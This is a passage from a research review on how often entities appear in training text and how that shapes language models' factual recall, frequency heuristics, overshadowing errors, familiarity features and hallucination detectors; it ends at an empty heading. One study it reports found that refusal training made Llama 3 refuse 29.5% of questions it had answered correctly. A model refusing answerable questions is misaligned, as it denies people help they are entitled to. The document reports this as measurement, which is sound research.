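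### Removing mentions during training

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) saved compute by repeating only a short stretch of training. They used OLMo-2, whose developers published both the training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The researchers looked for facts that a model first got right at a particular checkpoint and continued to get right later. They went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced the relevant documents in the text that followed, and repeated that stretch of training. They left all other documents unchanged and in the same order.

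In one version, the researchers replaced the 0.5% to 4.7% of documents that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as France and Paris. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. In a second version, the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either entity, and the models learned none of the facts. Documents that mention France without Paris therefore seem to help a model learn that Paris is its capital. Models learned the facts sooner when the researchers moved documents that mentioned both entities earlier in training.

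The second version replaced 17 to 44% of the documents, which could have harmed learning in general. But accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the damage was specific to the entities removed. A more serious limitation is that the experiments covered only short stretches near the start of training. The models had already seen documents about the same entities, which may explain why they still learned many facts in the first version.

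Deleting mentions without replacing them leaves a model with less text to learn from, which is also a problem in the retraining test by Kandpal and colleagues. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training an English model on Persian text and tested it in Persian on 500 facts. One version of the Persian text omitted every sentence that named the subject of any of these facts. The control omitted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that named a subject or an answer.

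Without the Persian sentences about a subject, the model could use only what it had learned in English, and most facts did not transfer. Facts about Persian subjects, which appear far less often in the English corpus than globally famous ones, transferred at rates close to chance. Facts about the Persian subjects with the most English mentions transferred moderately well. Oji and colleagues changed only the Persian text, so the link between English mention counts and transfer is still a correlation.

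### Three phases in learning to compare countries

To study how mention counts affect reasoning, Chan and colleagues trained small models to compare countries. The models had 163 million parameters, and each made two passes over about 1.1 billion tokens, mostly ordinary text from the OLMo-2 corpus. Because models this small do not learn to compare countries from ordinary text alone, the researchers added sentences that name two countries and correctly state which has the larger total area. These sentences made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the training data.

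For France and Brazil, the frequency heuristic gives France and the correct comparison gives Brazil. A model could also always choose the country in a particular position, such as the first one named. To find out which strategy a model was using, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to its choices at each checkpoint. The regression estimates the probability *p* that the model chooses the first country:

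*p* = σ(*b* + *w*₁ log(*n*₁/*n*₂) + *w*₂ log(*v*₁/*v*₂))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The two countries' mention counts up to that point in training are *n*₁ and *n*₂, and their areas are *v*₁ and *v*₂. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ measure how strongly the choices follow each ratio. The constant *b* captures any preference for the first or second position, because every pair appears in both orders. For France and Brazil, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio is 0.50 for mentions in the full OLMo-2 corpus and −1.19 for area, so mentions favour France and area favours Brazil.

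The researchers measured each feature's importance by its drop-one accuracy, which is how much worse the regression predicts the model's choices without that feature. If the regression predicts 80% of the choices with all three features and 65% without mention counts, the drop-one accuracy for mention counts is 15 points. This measure can understate a feature's importance when another feature can partly replace it. Here, mention counts and areas have a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales.

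The models first favoured the more frequent country, then a position in the prompt, and finally the correct answer, although some skipped a phase or never reached the last one.

| Comparison sentences | Frequency | Position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts until the end | Never appears |
| 0.01% | Same | Lasts until the end | Never appears |
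| 0.1% | Same | Short phase | Appears around step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | No phase | Appears within 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was almost identical in all four conditions, so it did not depend on the comparison sentences. It was short compared with the full training run of about 7,560 steps. The researchers saved a checkpoint only every 200 steps, so the peak may have been slightly earlier or later.

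The models learned the task only when comparison sentences made up more than 0.01% of the training data. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, 0.01% is about 5,000 sentences and 0.1% is about 50,000, while there are more than 23,000 pairs of countries. The threshold probably depends on the number of countries and the size of the model.

The models could have memorised the answer for each pair. To check, Chan and colleagues trained another model on 1% of comparison sentences but left out a random fifth of the pairs. Late in training, the area feature was about as important for these unseen pairs as for the others, so the model had learned something more general. It could have worked out a ranking of countries from the other comparisons without learning their areas. This is more likely because models trained without comparison sentences never learned the task.

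### Making mentions equally frequent

To test whether uneven mention counts cause the frequency phase, Chan and colleagues selected ordinary text that mentions each country about equally often, and did the same for the comparison sentences. They then trained models on all four combinations of even or uneven ordinary text with even or uneven comparison sentences. Comparison sentences made up 0.1% of the data in each combination.

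The frequency phase was strong when the ordinary text was uneven, whether or not the comparison sentences were even. It was much weaker when the ordinary text was even, and it almost disappeared when the comparison sentences were even too. Models trained with both kinds of data even also learned the correct comparison earliest and relied on it most. The results were similar when models compared countries by gross domestic product. But for people's birth years, the comparison sentences mattered more, possibly because ordinary text mentions the people so rarely. The most mentioned person appeared 9,598 times in that text, compared with 165,998 times for the most mentioned country.

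Part of the effect on the frequency phase is unavoidable, because a model cannot favor the more frequent country when all countries are equally frequent. The faster learning is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. Making the counts even gave nearly every country about 10,000 mentions, whereas the rarest country in the uneven text had 26. The models may have learned faster because the text mentioned the rare countries often enough, rather than because no country dominated.

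Selecting different text also changes its topics. Chan and colleagues give the example of replacing passages about United States politics with passages about tropical fruit in Madagascar. The experiment therefore shows that changing the training passages can weaken the frequency phase, but not that the change in entity counts causes the whole effect.

Even late in training, models trained on uneven data were more accurate when the correct country was the more frequent one. This suggests that the frequency heuristic weakens but does not disappear. Differences in difficulty could also contribute, because the two countries' areas usually differ more when the larger country is also the more frequent one.

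Zucchet and colleagues varied how often each invented person appeared in the training biographies. When a few people appeared much more often than others, models spent less time in the early stall during which they had learned only population statistics. The frequent people appeared often enough for the models to learn how to link names to attributes, and the models could then apply this to everyone else. But they then took longer to learn about the rare people.

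For a fixed training run, the best distribution of appearances across people became more uneven as the number of people grew or the training time shrank. Changing the distribution during training worked even better because it could shorten the early stall without slowing later learning as much.

### The same phases in larger models

Chan and colleagues then applied the regression to checkpoints of four OLMo-2 models trained only on ordinary text. They tested nine comparisons of countries, US states, universities, films and people, each in two versions, such as asking for the larger or the smaller country, for a total of 18 variants.

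At the first public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the most important feature in 15 of the 18 variants. These included eight of the nine reversed questions, where the more frequent entity is usually the wrong answer. For example, a model that picks the more frequent name will choose China over Luxembourg even when asked for the smaller country, a mistake that early knowledge of their areas would not produce.

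The frequency phase may begin earlier. When the researchers reran the first 1,000 training steps of the 1-billion-parameter model, frequency was already the most important feature after 200 steps for seven of the nine standard comparisons. But some of the effects were tiny. For film release years, removing frequency lowered the regression's accuracy by 0.6 points.

The preference for a position appeared later. After 84 billion tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model chose the person named second in 72.5% of pairs when asked who was born more recently. On other tasks, it more often chose the person named first.

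The 32-billion-parameter model began to compare country areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion. The two smaller models never learned the task and continued to rely on position. Lehmann and colleagues similarly found that order had a stronger effect than popularity in finished models. At the end of its main pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter model chose the right country in both orders for 78% of pairs and the wrong one in both orders for 9%.

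The similar order of phases suggests that the small experiments are relevant to larger models. But nobody changed the large models' training data, so their results cannot show that uneven mentions caused the early phase. The order also varied across tasks, and the 32-billion-parameter model did not learn all the comparisons.

### When a common answer overshadows a rare one

A language model can answer with a frequent name even when the question clearly points to a rare one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The model named Kaplan, who wrote a more famous paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. This is an example of knowledge overshadowing, in which a model neglects the details that distinguish a prompt from a similar, more common one and gives the answer to the common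 one.

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of statements that share some wording but have different answers. They defined the relative hallucination rate as

*R* = HR / RR

where HR is how often the model gives the common answer to a prompt from the rarer set, and RR is how often it gives that answer correctly to a prompt from the common set. If the model is right on 90% of the common prompts and gives the same answer to 45% of the rare ones, *R* is 0.5. A follow-up, *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), also reports the absolute rate, which prevents poor recall of the common statements from inflating the result.

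Zhang and colleagues found that *R* rose with the logarithm of three quantities:

- relative popularity, *P*, the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones;
- relative length, *L*, the length of the shared and distinguishing wording together divided by the length of the distinguishing wording alone;
- model size, *S*.

For popularity, the law is

*R* = *α* log(*P*/*P*c)

where *α* and *P*c are constants estimated from the data. The laws for length and size have the same form. Increasing the ratio of common to rare statements from 2:1 to 20:1 should therefore raise *R* by as much as increasing it from 10:1 to 100:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, because a model cannot give the wrong answer more than 100% of the time.

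The evidence comes from models trained from scratch on strings of random tokens, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. Random strings have no meaning, so the rare ones were not about harder subjects. To test the law on ordinary language, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts and compared the results with predictions from the random strings. The average error was 8.0% of the observed rate, so a prediction would typically be off by about 4 percentage points when the observed rate was 50%.

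In the ordinary-language tests, each group contained one statement with the rare answer and between 2 and 100 with the common one. For example, a group might place five events in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and a model trained on it might then place the Istanbul event in Dubai too. The rare statement appeared just as often in every group, so overshadowing does not happen only because the model saw rare facts too few times. But the experiments varied how often an answer appeared in similar contexts, not how often the text mentioned an entity overall.

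The effect of model size is harder to apply to real models. Larger models showed more overshadowing in these tests, but in ordinary use they usually know more rare facts and compare entities more accurately. The test models learned from small, repetitive datasets in which ignoring the distinguishing words often worked. They also came from several model families, so size was not the only difference between them.

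Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They prove an upper limit on the error on common statements, and this limit falls as the number of common statements grows. A model that generalises well from common statements may also apply their answer to rare ones. But the proof covers only common statements, so only the experiments support the law for errors on rare statements.

There is less evidence from models trained on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues report an OLMo model's answers to five questions. When asked to name outstanding male nurses, the model included soccer players. They also told GPT-4o that a dead cat was in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely the cat was to be alive when the box was opened. The model correctly answered 0% when the description was short, but 50% when it included more of the thought experiment.

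### Reducing overshadowing when a model answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a model chooses its next token and needs no further training. It masks words in the prompt one at a time and checks how the probabilities change. If the model gives much the same answers without a word, it may be neglecting that word. CoDA then scores each possible next token by

log *p*(token | full prompt) − log *p*(token | masked prompt)

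Suppose someone asks a model for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and its most probable answer is Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. With "African" in the prompt, the model might give Bengio a probability of 30% and an African researcher 5%. Without that word, the probabilities might be 40% and 1%. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.75 for Bengio and 5 for the African researcher, so CoDA chooses the African researcher. To avoid absurd answers, CoDA considers only tokens at least one hundredth as probable as the most probable token.

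By Bayes' rule, these ratios measure how strongly the masked word favours each answer. When CoDA detects overshadowing, it therefore largely removes the prior instead of weighing it against the evidence. This helps when the prior is misleading but could hurt when it is sound.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with ordinary decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and with CoDA.

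| Test | Llama-2-7B | With CoDA | Mistral-7B | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs that must end in an unusual word | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Documents with a replaced answer | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Invented events and their dates | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Synthetic statements | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

These tests were designed so that a common answer conflicts with the correct one, which favours a method that removes the prior. On general benchmarks, the effects on Llama-2-7B were small and mixed. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on Natural Questions but fell by 1.8 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and by 1.5 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Both models are old, and stronger ones may neglect fewer words to begin with.

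### Correcting the imbalance with further training

Another approach is to train a model further on rare facts, but extra training does not always help. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes models that continued pretraining on updated facts. Recall improved briefly for frequently mentioned entities and then declined, while recall for rare entities improved little at any stage. The study did not change how often the original corpus mentioned each entity, so other differences between frequent and rare entities could explain these results.

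Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that a model should first learn to avoid common wrong answers. Suppose a corpus says 1,000 times that brand A's shoes are red and once that brand B's are blue. A model can ignore the brand, always predict "red" and be right 99.9% of the time. Extra training on "blue" then has to overcome the high probability the model already gives to "red" for brand B.

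To find such answers, the researchers ask a model many questions of the same type and collect the 20 answers it gives most often. For each training question, they draw five wrong answers from this list and pair each with the correct one. They then train the model with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. They simultaneously continue training the model on the correct answers with ordinary next-token prediction. Despite its name, PretrainRL takes place after the model's original pretraining.

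On PopQA, the new method raised accuracy from 13% to 38% for Qwen3-4B, from 16% to 49% for Qwen3-8B and from 19% to 63% for Qwen3-14B. Ordinary continued training on the same questions produced most of this gain in the two smaller models, bringing them to 30% and 39%. Preference training alone lowered their accuracy to 10% and 13%, so discouraging wrong answers helped only when the models also learned the right ones.

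Liu and colleagues also appear to have trained the models on three repetitions of the same PopQA questions they used to test them. The results therefore show that the method helps models memorise a given list of rare facts, but not that it improves their knowledge of rare entities in general. The method also lowered Qwen3-4B's score by almost 6 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 2.7 points on school mathematics problems, though it raised the model's score on a harder mathematics test by 2.8 points.

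## Measurements inside the model

Retraining can show that mention counts change a model's answers, but not what they change inside the model. To study that, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes at every layer for each token of a prompt. Unlike the weights, activations vary with the prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 activations per token at each layer, so researchers treat them as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions.

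A property has a linear representation if it corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. If the familiarity of a name is represented this way, it can be computed from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Researchers often look for such directions with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns the weights from labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

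### When facts become linearly readable

The link between a subject and a fact about it can also be linear. A model that completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" does so through many nonlinear steps, but for some relations one formula gives almost the same result for nearly every subject:

*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the activation at the subject's name in a middle layer, and *o* is the final activation, which determines the answer. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every musician.

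Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why this works for some relations and not others. They fitted the formula to 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, using eight examples of each. They tested the formula by using it to edit activations, for example changing the one for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", and measured how often the edits worked.

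The success rate of edits correlated with the average number of times that the subject and answer appeared together in the training text (0.82). The correlations with their separate counts were lower, at 0.66 for subjects and 0.59 for answers. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the joint count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training made no difference.

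These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they do not show how many mentions a single fact needs. Nobody varied the counts, and relations that are common in text may also be simpler. Models can recall facts that lack this structure. Given worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the edits worked only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average.

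Merullo and colleagues also estimated mention counts from how well the formula worked. This could help with models whose weights are public but whose training text is not. A regression fitted to OLMo-7B estimated the counts of answers in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. A regression fitted to GPT-J did the same for OLMo-7B's training text 49% of the time, compared with 41% for guessing the average. Estimates for individual names can be far off. The Pile mentions Princess Diana 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

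### Features for known and unknown names

A linear probe can find only a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation *x* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Training penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and the number of nonzero strengths *a*, so only a few directions are active at once. Each direction is called a feature. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is active.

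In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. The same few features separated the two groups for basketball players, films, cities and songs. One was active on unknown names, such as the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the, also made-up, film "20 Angry Men", and another on known names, such as LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

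The researchers tested whether the model uses these features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. They asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. Boosting the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse to answer almost all of them, and removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Boosting the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown.

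Boosting the unknown-entity feature also affected recall. The attention heads that normally fetch an entity's attributes attended less to its name, even when the name was well known. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, before any chat training, so they suggest that training a model to refuse repurposes an existing mechanism. However, the steering was strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the activation itself, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

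A model can recognise an entity and still answer some questions about it incorrectly, so Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that differ between right and wrong answers. They scored each feature by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item from one group scores higher than one from the other. The best feature reached 0.732, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation".

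### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, traced which features promote or suppress others, and tested the results by changing features in the original model.

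The model appears to refuse by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active from the start of any chat, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball, but it declined to answer for Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

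The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model declined without any suppression when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

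Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such misfires as cases in which the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That is too strong for this example, because the wrong paper was from Karpathy's field. The model seems to have learned what he works on without learning which papers he wrote. This is a likely result of training on text that often mentions a person but seldom lists their papers, although Lindsey and colleagues did not count mentions.

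The researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. They also had to change the features by much more than the features naturally vary. Boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism.

### Familiarity without accuracy

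Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both familiarity and accuracy in four versions of the Polish model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names for each of four types: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before the models wrote anything, linear probes separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

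Two simpler measures need no training and depend only on how concentrated a layer's activity is. One of them divides each neuron's squared activation by the layer's total, then adds up the squares of these shares. The result is 1 if a single neuron is active and 1/100 if 100 neurons are equally active. For every model and type of name, the better of the two measures scored about 0.95 or higher. Neither measure was always the better one, and one measure alone could score as low as about 0.90. The better measure separated famous names from real but obscure ones just as well, so its scores were not due only to the odd spelling of invented names.

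Under strict grading, the largest model answered correctly in all five attempts for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. More lenient grading raised these figures to 33 and 6. Neither the probes nor the simpler measures reliably separated right answers from wrong ones for these athletes, but with only 42 names, the test could easily have missed a weak signal.

The models also almost never used the familiarity signal. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented names, and refused only twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals.

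### Errors that look like correct answers

A strong association, such as the one between Barack Obama and Chicago, can lead a model to the right answer on one question and a wrong answer on another. The right and wrong answers may therefore look alike inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using 12,293 factual prompts on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion).

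To separate such errors from blind guesses, the researchers blocked the flow of attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The mix depended heavily on how popular the subject was, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

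| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three groups | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest of three groups | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors therefore occurred mainly with popular subjects, though even there they made up only about 29% of errors (14 of 48).

Internally, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. Both had similarly large activations at the subject's name, and similar amounts of information flowed from the name to the end of the prompt. In the later layers, activations at the end of the prompt varied widely between subjects for both correct answers and associated errors. They varied less for unassociated errors, as if the wording of the question mattered more than the name.

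Some of this resemblance follows from the definition, because an error counts as associated when the name influences it at least as much as it influences a typical correct answer. Cheang and colleagues therefore also altered the activations at the name and at the end of the prompt. Both changes affected correct answers and associated errors similarly, which supports their view that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. This evidence is not fully independent of the definition, because errors selected for one kind of dependence on the name will tend to show other kinds too.

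### What this means for hallucination detectors

Many hallucination detectors use a model's internal signals to flag answers that are likely to be false. Cheang and colleagues tested several on Llama 3, and the table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each of the two kinds of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
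| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views alone detected unassociated errors almost as well as the internal signals did. A detector can therefore score well largely by measuring how obscure a subject is, which does little to catch false claims about famous people.

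An overall score can hide this weakness. About 84% of Llama 3's errors were unassociated, so a detector with the scores in the third row would have an overall AUROC of

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

This looks reliable even though the detector is poor at catching associated errors.

Training models to refuse had the same difficulty. After training on unassociated errors, Llama 3 refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had produced them to only 33%.

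A training experiment gives causal evidence that strong associations weaken detectors. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. A person's surname determined an attribute such as birth city with probability *ρ*, and otherwise the attribute was random. Several detectors worked well when *ρ* was 0, but most did badly when it was 0.9. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people said it less often as *ρ* rose, and larger models were no better.

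High confidence is partly justified in this experiment. At a *ρ* of 0.9, guessing from the surname is right at least nine times out of ten, provided that new people follow the same pattern. The prior then matches the base rate, and if a person was absent from the training data, the model has no information that would identify them as an exception.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on ordinary text. They measured the association between the entities in a question and those in the model's answer by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. Models answered more confidently and consistently when the association was stronger. For the strongest associations, most detectors applied to GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B were barely better than chance. Association is different from fame, and in a test on scientists, *Understanding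 Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous.

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 for linear probes on four benchmarks and interprets them as a signal of truthfulness. The evaluation used pairs of right and wrong answers, which may differ in wording as well as in truth, so the high scores do not establish that a probe would catch a model's own associated errors.

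### Reducing the influence of the prior

A model's prior can lead it to give a more common answer even when it has worked out the right one. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*. The model had to count repeated letters, decode words with each letter shifted one place along the alphabet, and form a word from the first letters of other words. These tasks were not mainly about named entities.

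In one cipher problem, the model decoded all seven letters of "infidel" correctly, one per line, and then gave the answer as "infield". In the counting task, it did well when the length was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, and got most other lengths entirely wrong.

To locate the prior, the researchers asked the model to guess an answer before seeing the problem. They then compared these guesses with the answers each layer favoured once the model had the problem. Most layers correlated with the prior on either all questions or none, which suggests that only some layers carry it.

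The researchers tried two remedies. First, they added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, with slightly different wording for the cipher. Second, they fine-tuned either the whole model or a single layer on 2,000 to 8,000 examples. None of the test answers appeared in the fine-tuning data, so memorising answers could not help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Counting | Cipher | First letters |
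|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Added instruction | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Fine-tuning the best layer | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

The added instruction contains no information about the solution, so its success on two of the tasks is good evidence that the model already had much of the ability they require. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because thousands of examples could also teach the skill itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on two tasks where the prior should matter little, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. Performance on these tasks improved much less. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the counting task no longer depended on how common the right number was. It fell as the sequences got longer, as it would if the remaining errors came from difficulty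 with counting.

Simpler interventions on the activations failed. The accuracy of linear probes fell to almost 0% on answers that were not in their training data. Steering the model towards the prompt and away from its prior, using a direction identified in earlier research, lowered accuracy on both tasks with reported results.

In all three tasks, the prompt contained everything the model needed to find the answer, which is often not the case for questions about rare entities. If a model never stored a footballer's birthplace, weakening its preference for large cities cannot supply the right town, though it might make the model less confident in a wrong one.

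## Tests that put evidence about an entity in the prompt

A knowledge conflict occurs when text in a prompt contradicts what a model has stored about an entity. Researchers create these conflicts to control the evidence and see when a model answers from memory rather than from the prompt.

### Replacing a name in a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages from which a model had answered a question correctly and replaced the answer in each with another name, usually of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

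They measured this tendency with the memorization ratio:

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the model gives the original answer and *p*ₛ is how often it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 60 and something else to 20, the ratio is 25%.

The main model was T5, an early text-generating model, fine-tuned on Natural Questions. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers were not in that data. Most of the resistance therefore came from answers memorised during fine-tuning, so these results provide little evidence about pretraining. On questions from the fine-tuning data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

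The model also accepted the inserted name more often when that name was more popular, though again mainly on questions close to the fine-tuning data.

Models relied more on memory when the passages they saw during fine-tuning were less relevant. Adding passages with swapped names to the fine-tuning data cut the ratio on familiar questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

A passage with a swapped name is weaker evidence for the new answer than it seems, because the rest of the passage still fits the original answer. For example, if a passage says that war was declared on Taiwan on 6 April 1917, the date is a good reason to doubt the name.

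### Measuring how far a text moves an answer

The memorization ratio records only which answer a model gives, but a text can make a model less certain without changing its answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) defines two scores that capture such changes, based on the probabilities of all possible answers.

The persuasion score belongs to a particular context, meaning a text placed before a question:

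persuasion = KL(*p*(*A* | context, query) ‖ *p*(*A* | query))

*A* is the answer, and the query is a question about a particular entity. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, weighted by the answers' probabilities with the context, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability with the context and its probability without it. The result is 0 if the context doesn't change the probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

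The susceptibility score for an entity and a question is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how likely each context is. In these definitions, *p*(*A* | query) is also an average over the contexts, so it can differ from the model's answer to the question without any context.

Suppose the question is whether a musician plays the trumpet, and two equally likely contexts give opposite answers. For an unknown musician, a model might put the probability of "yes" at 0.95 after one context and 0.05 after the other. The average is 0.50, and each context has a persuasion score of

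0.95 ln(0.95/0.50) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.50) ≈ 0.495

so the susceptibility is also about 0.495 nats. For Miles Davis, the two probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.82, with an average of 0.90. The persuasion scores are then about 0.051 and 0.029, and the susceptibility is about 0.040 nats, less than a tenth as much. The model answers "yes" after both contexts, so the memorization ratio would miss the change from 0.98 to 0.82.

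Persuasion scores do not record the direction of a change, so a text counts as persuasive even if it makes the model more certain of its original answer or pushes it towards an unrelated third answer. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher persuasion scores than the others for 59% of open questions, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?". The same was true for only 34% of closed (yes-or-no) questions.

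### Familiarity sets a limit

Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models on 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages. For each kind, they wrote 600 short contexts and used 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, such as a person called Udo König. They approximated each model's answer by the next token it would produce.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the 122 closed ones. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model, which may have stored too little about the real entities.

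The researchers also searched about a third of the Pile and counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its answer. Susceptibility fell as this count rose, but the rank correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. The clearer pattern was that frequent entities rarely had very high susceptibility scores, while the scores of rare entities ranged from low to high.

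This is partly because susceptibility cannot exceed the entropy, or uncertainty, of the average answer. In the example, that limit is 0.325 nats for Miles Davis and 0.693 for the unknown musician. The unknown musician's score could still be much lower, and would be zero if the model ignored both contexts and gave "yes" a probability of 0.50 each time. A high mention count therefore lowers the maximum score but does not determine the score itself.

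Each entity appeared in only 6 of the experiment's 600 contexts, so its susceptibility score mostly measures how the model reacts to statements about other entities. A low score may show that the model is hard to distract, rather than that it resists contradictions about the entity itself.

Factors other than mention counts also matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which uses a persuasion score based on this one, reports an indicator that predicts persuasion better than a fact's popularity does.

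### What makes a text persuasive

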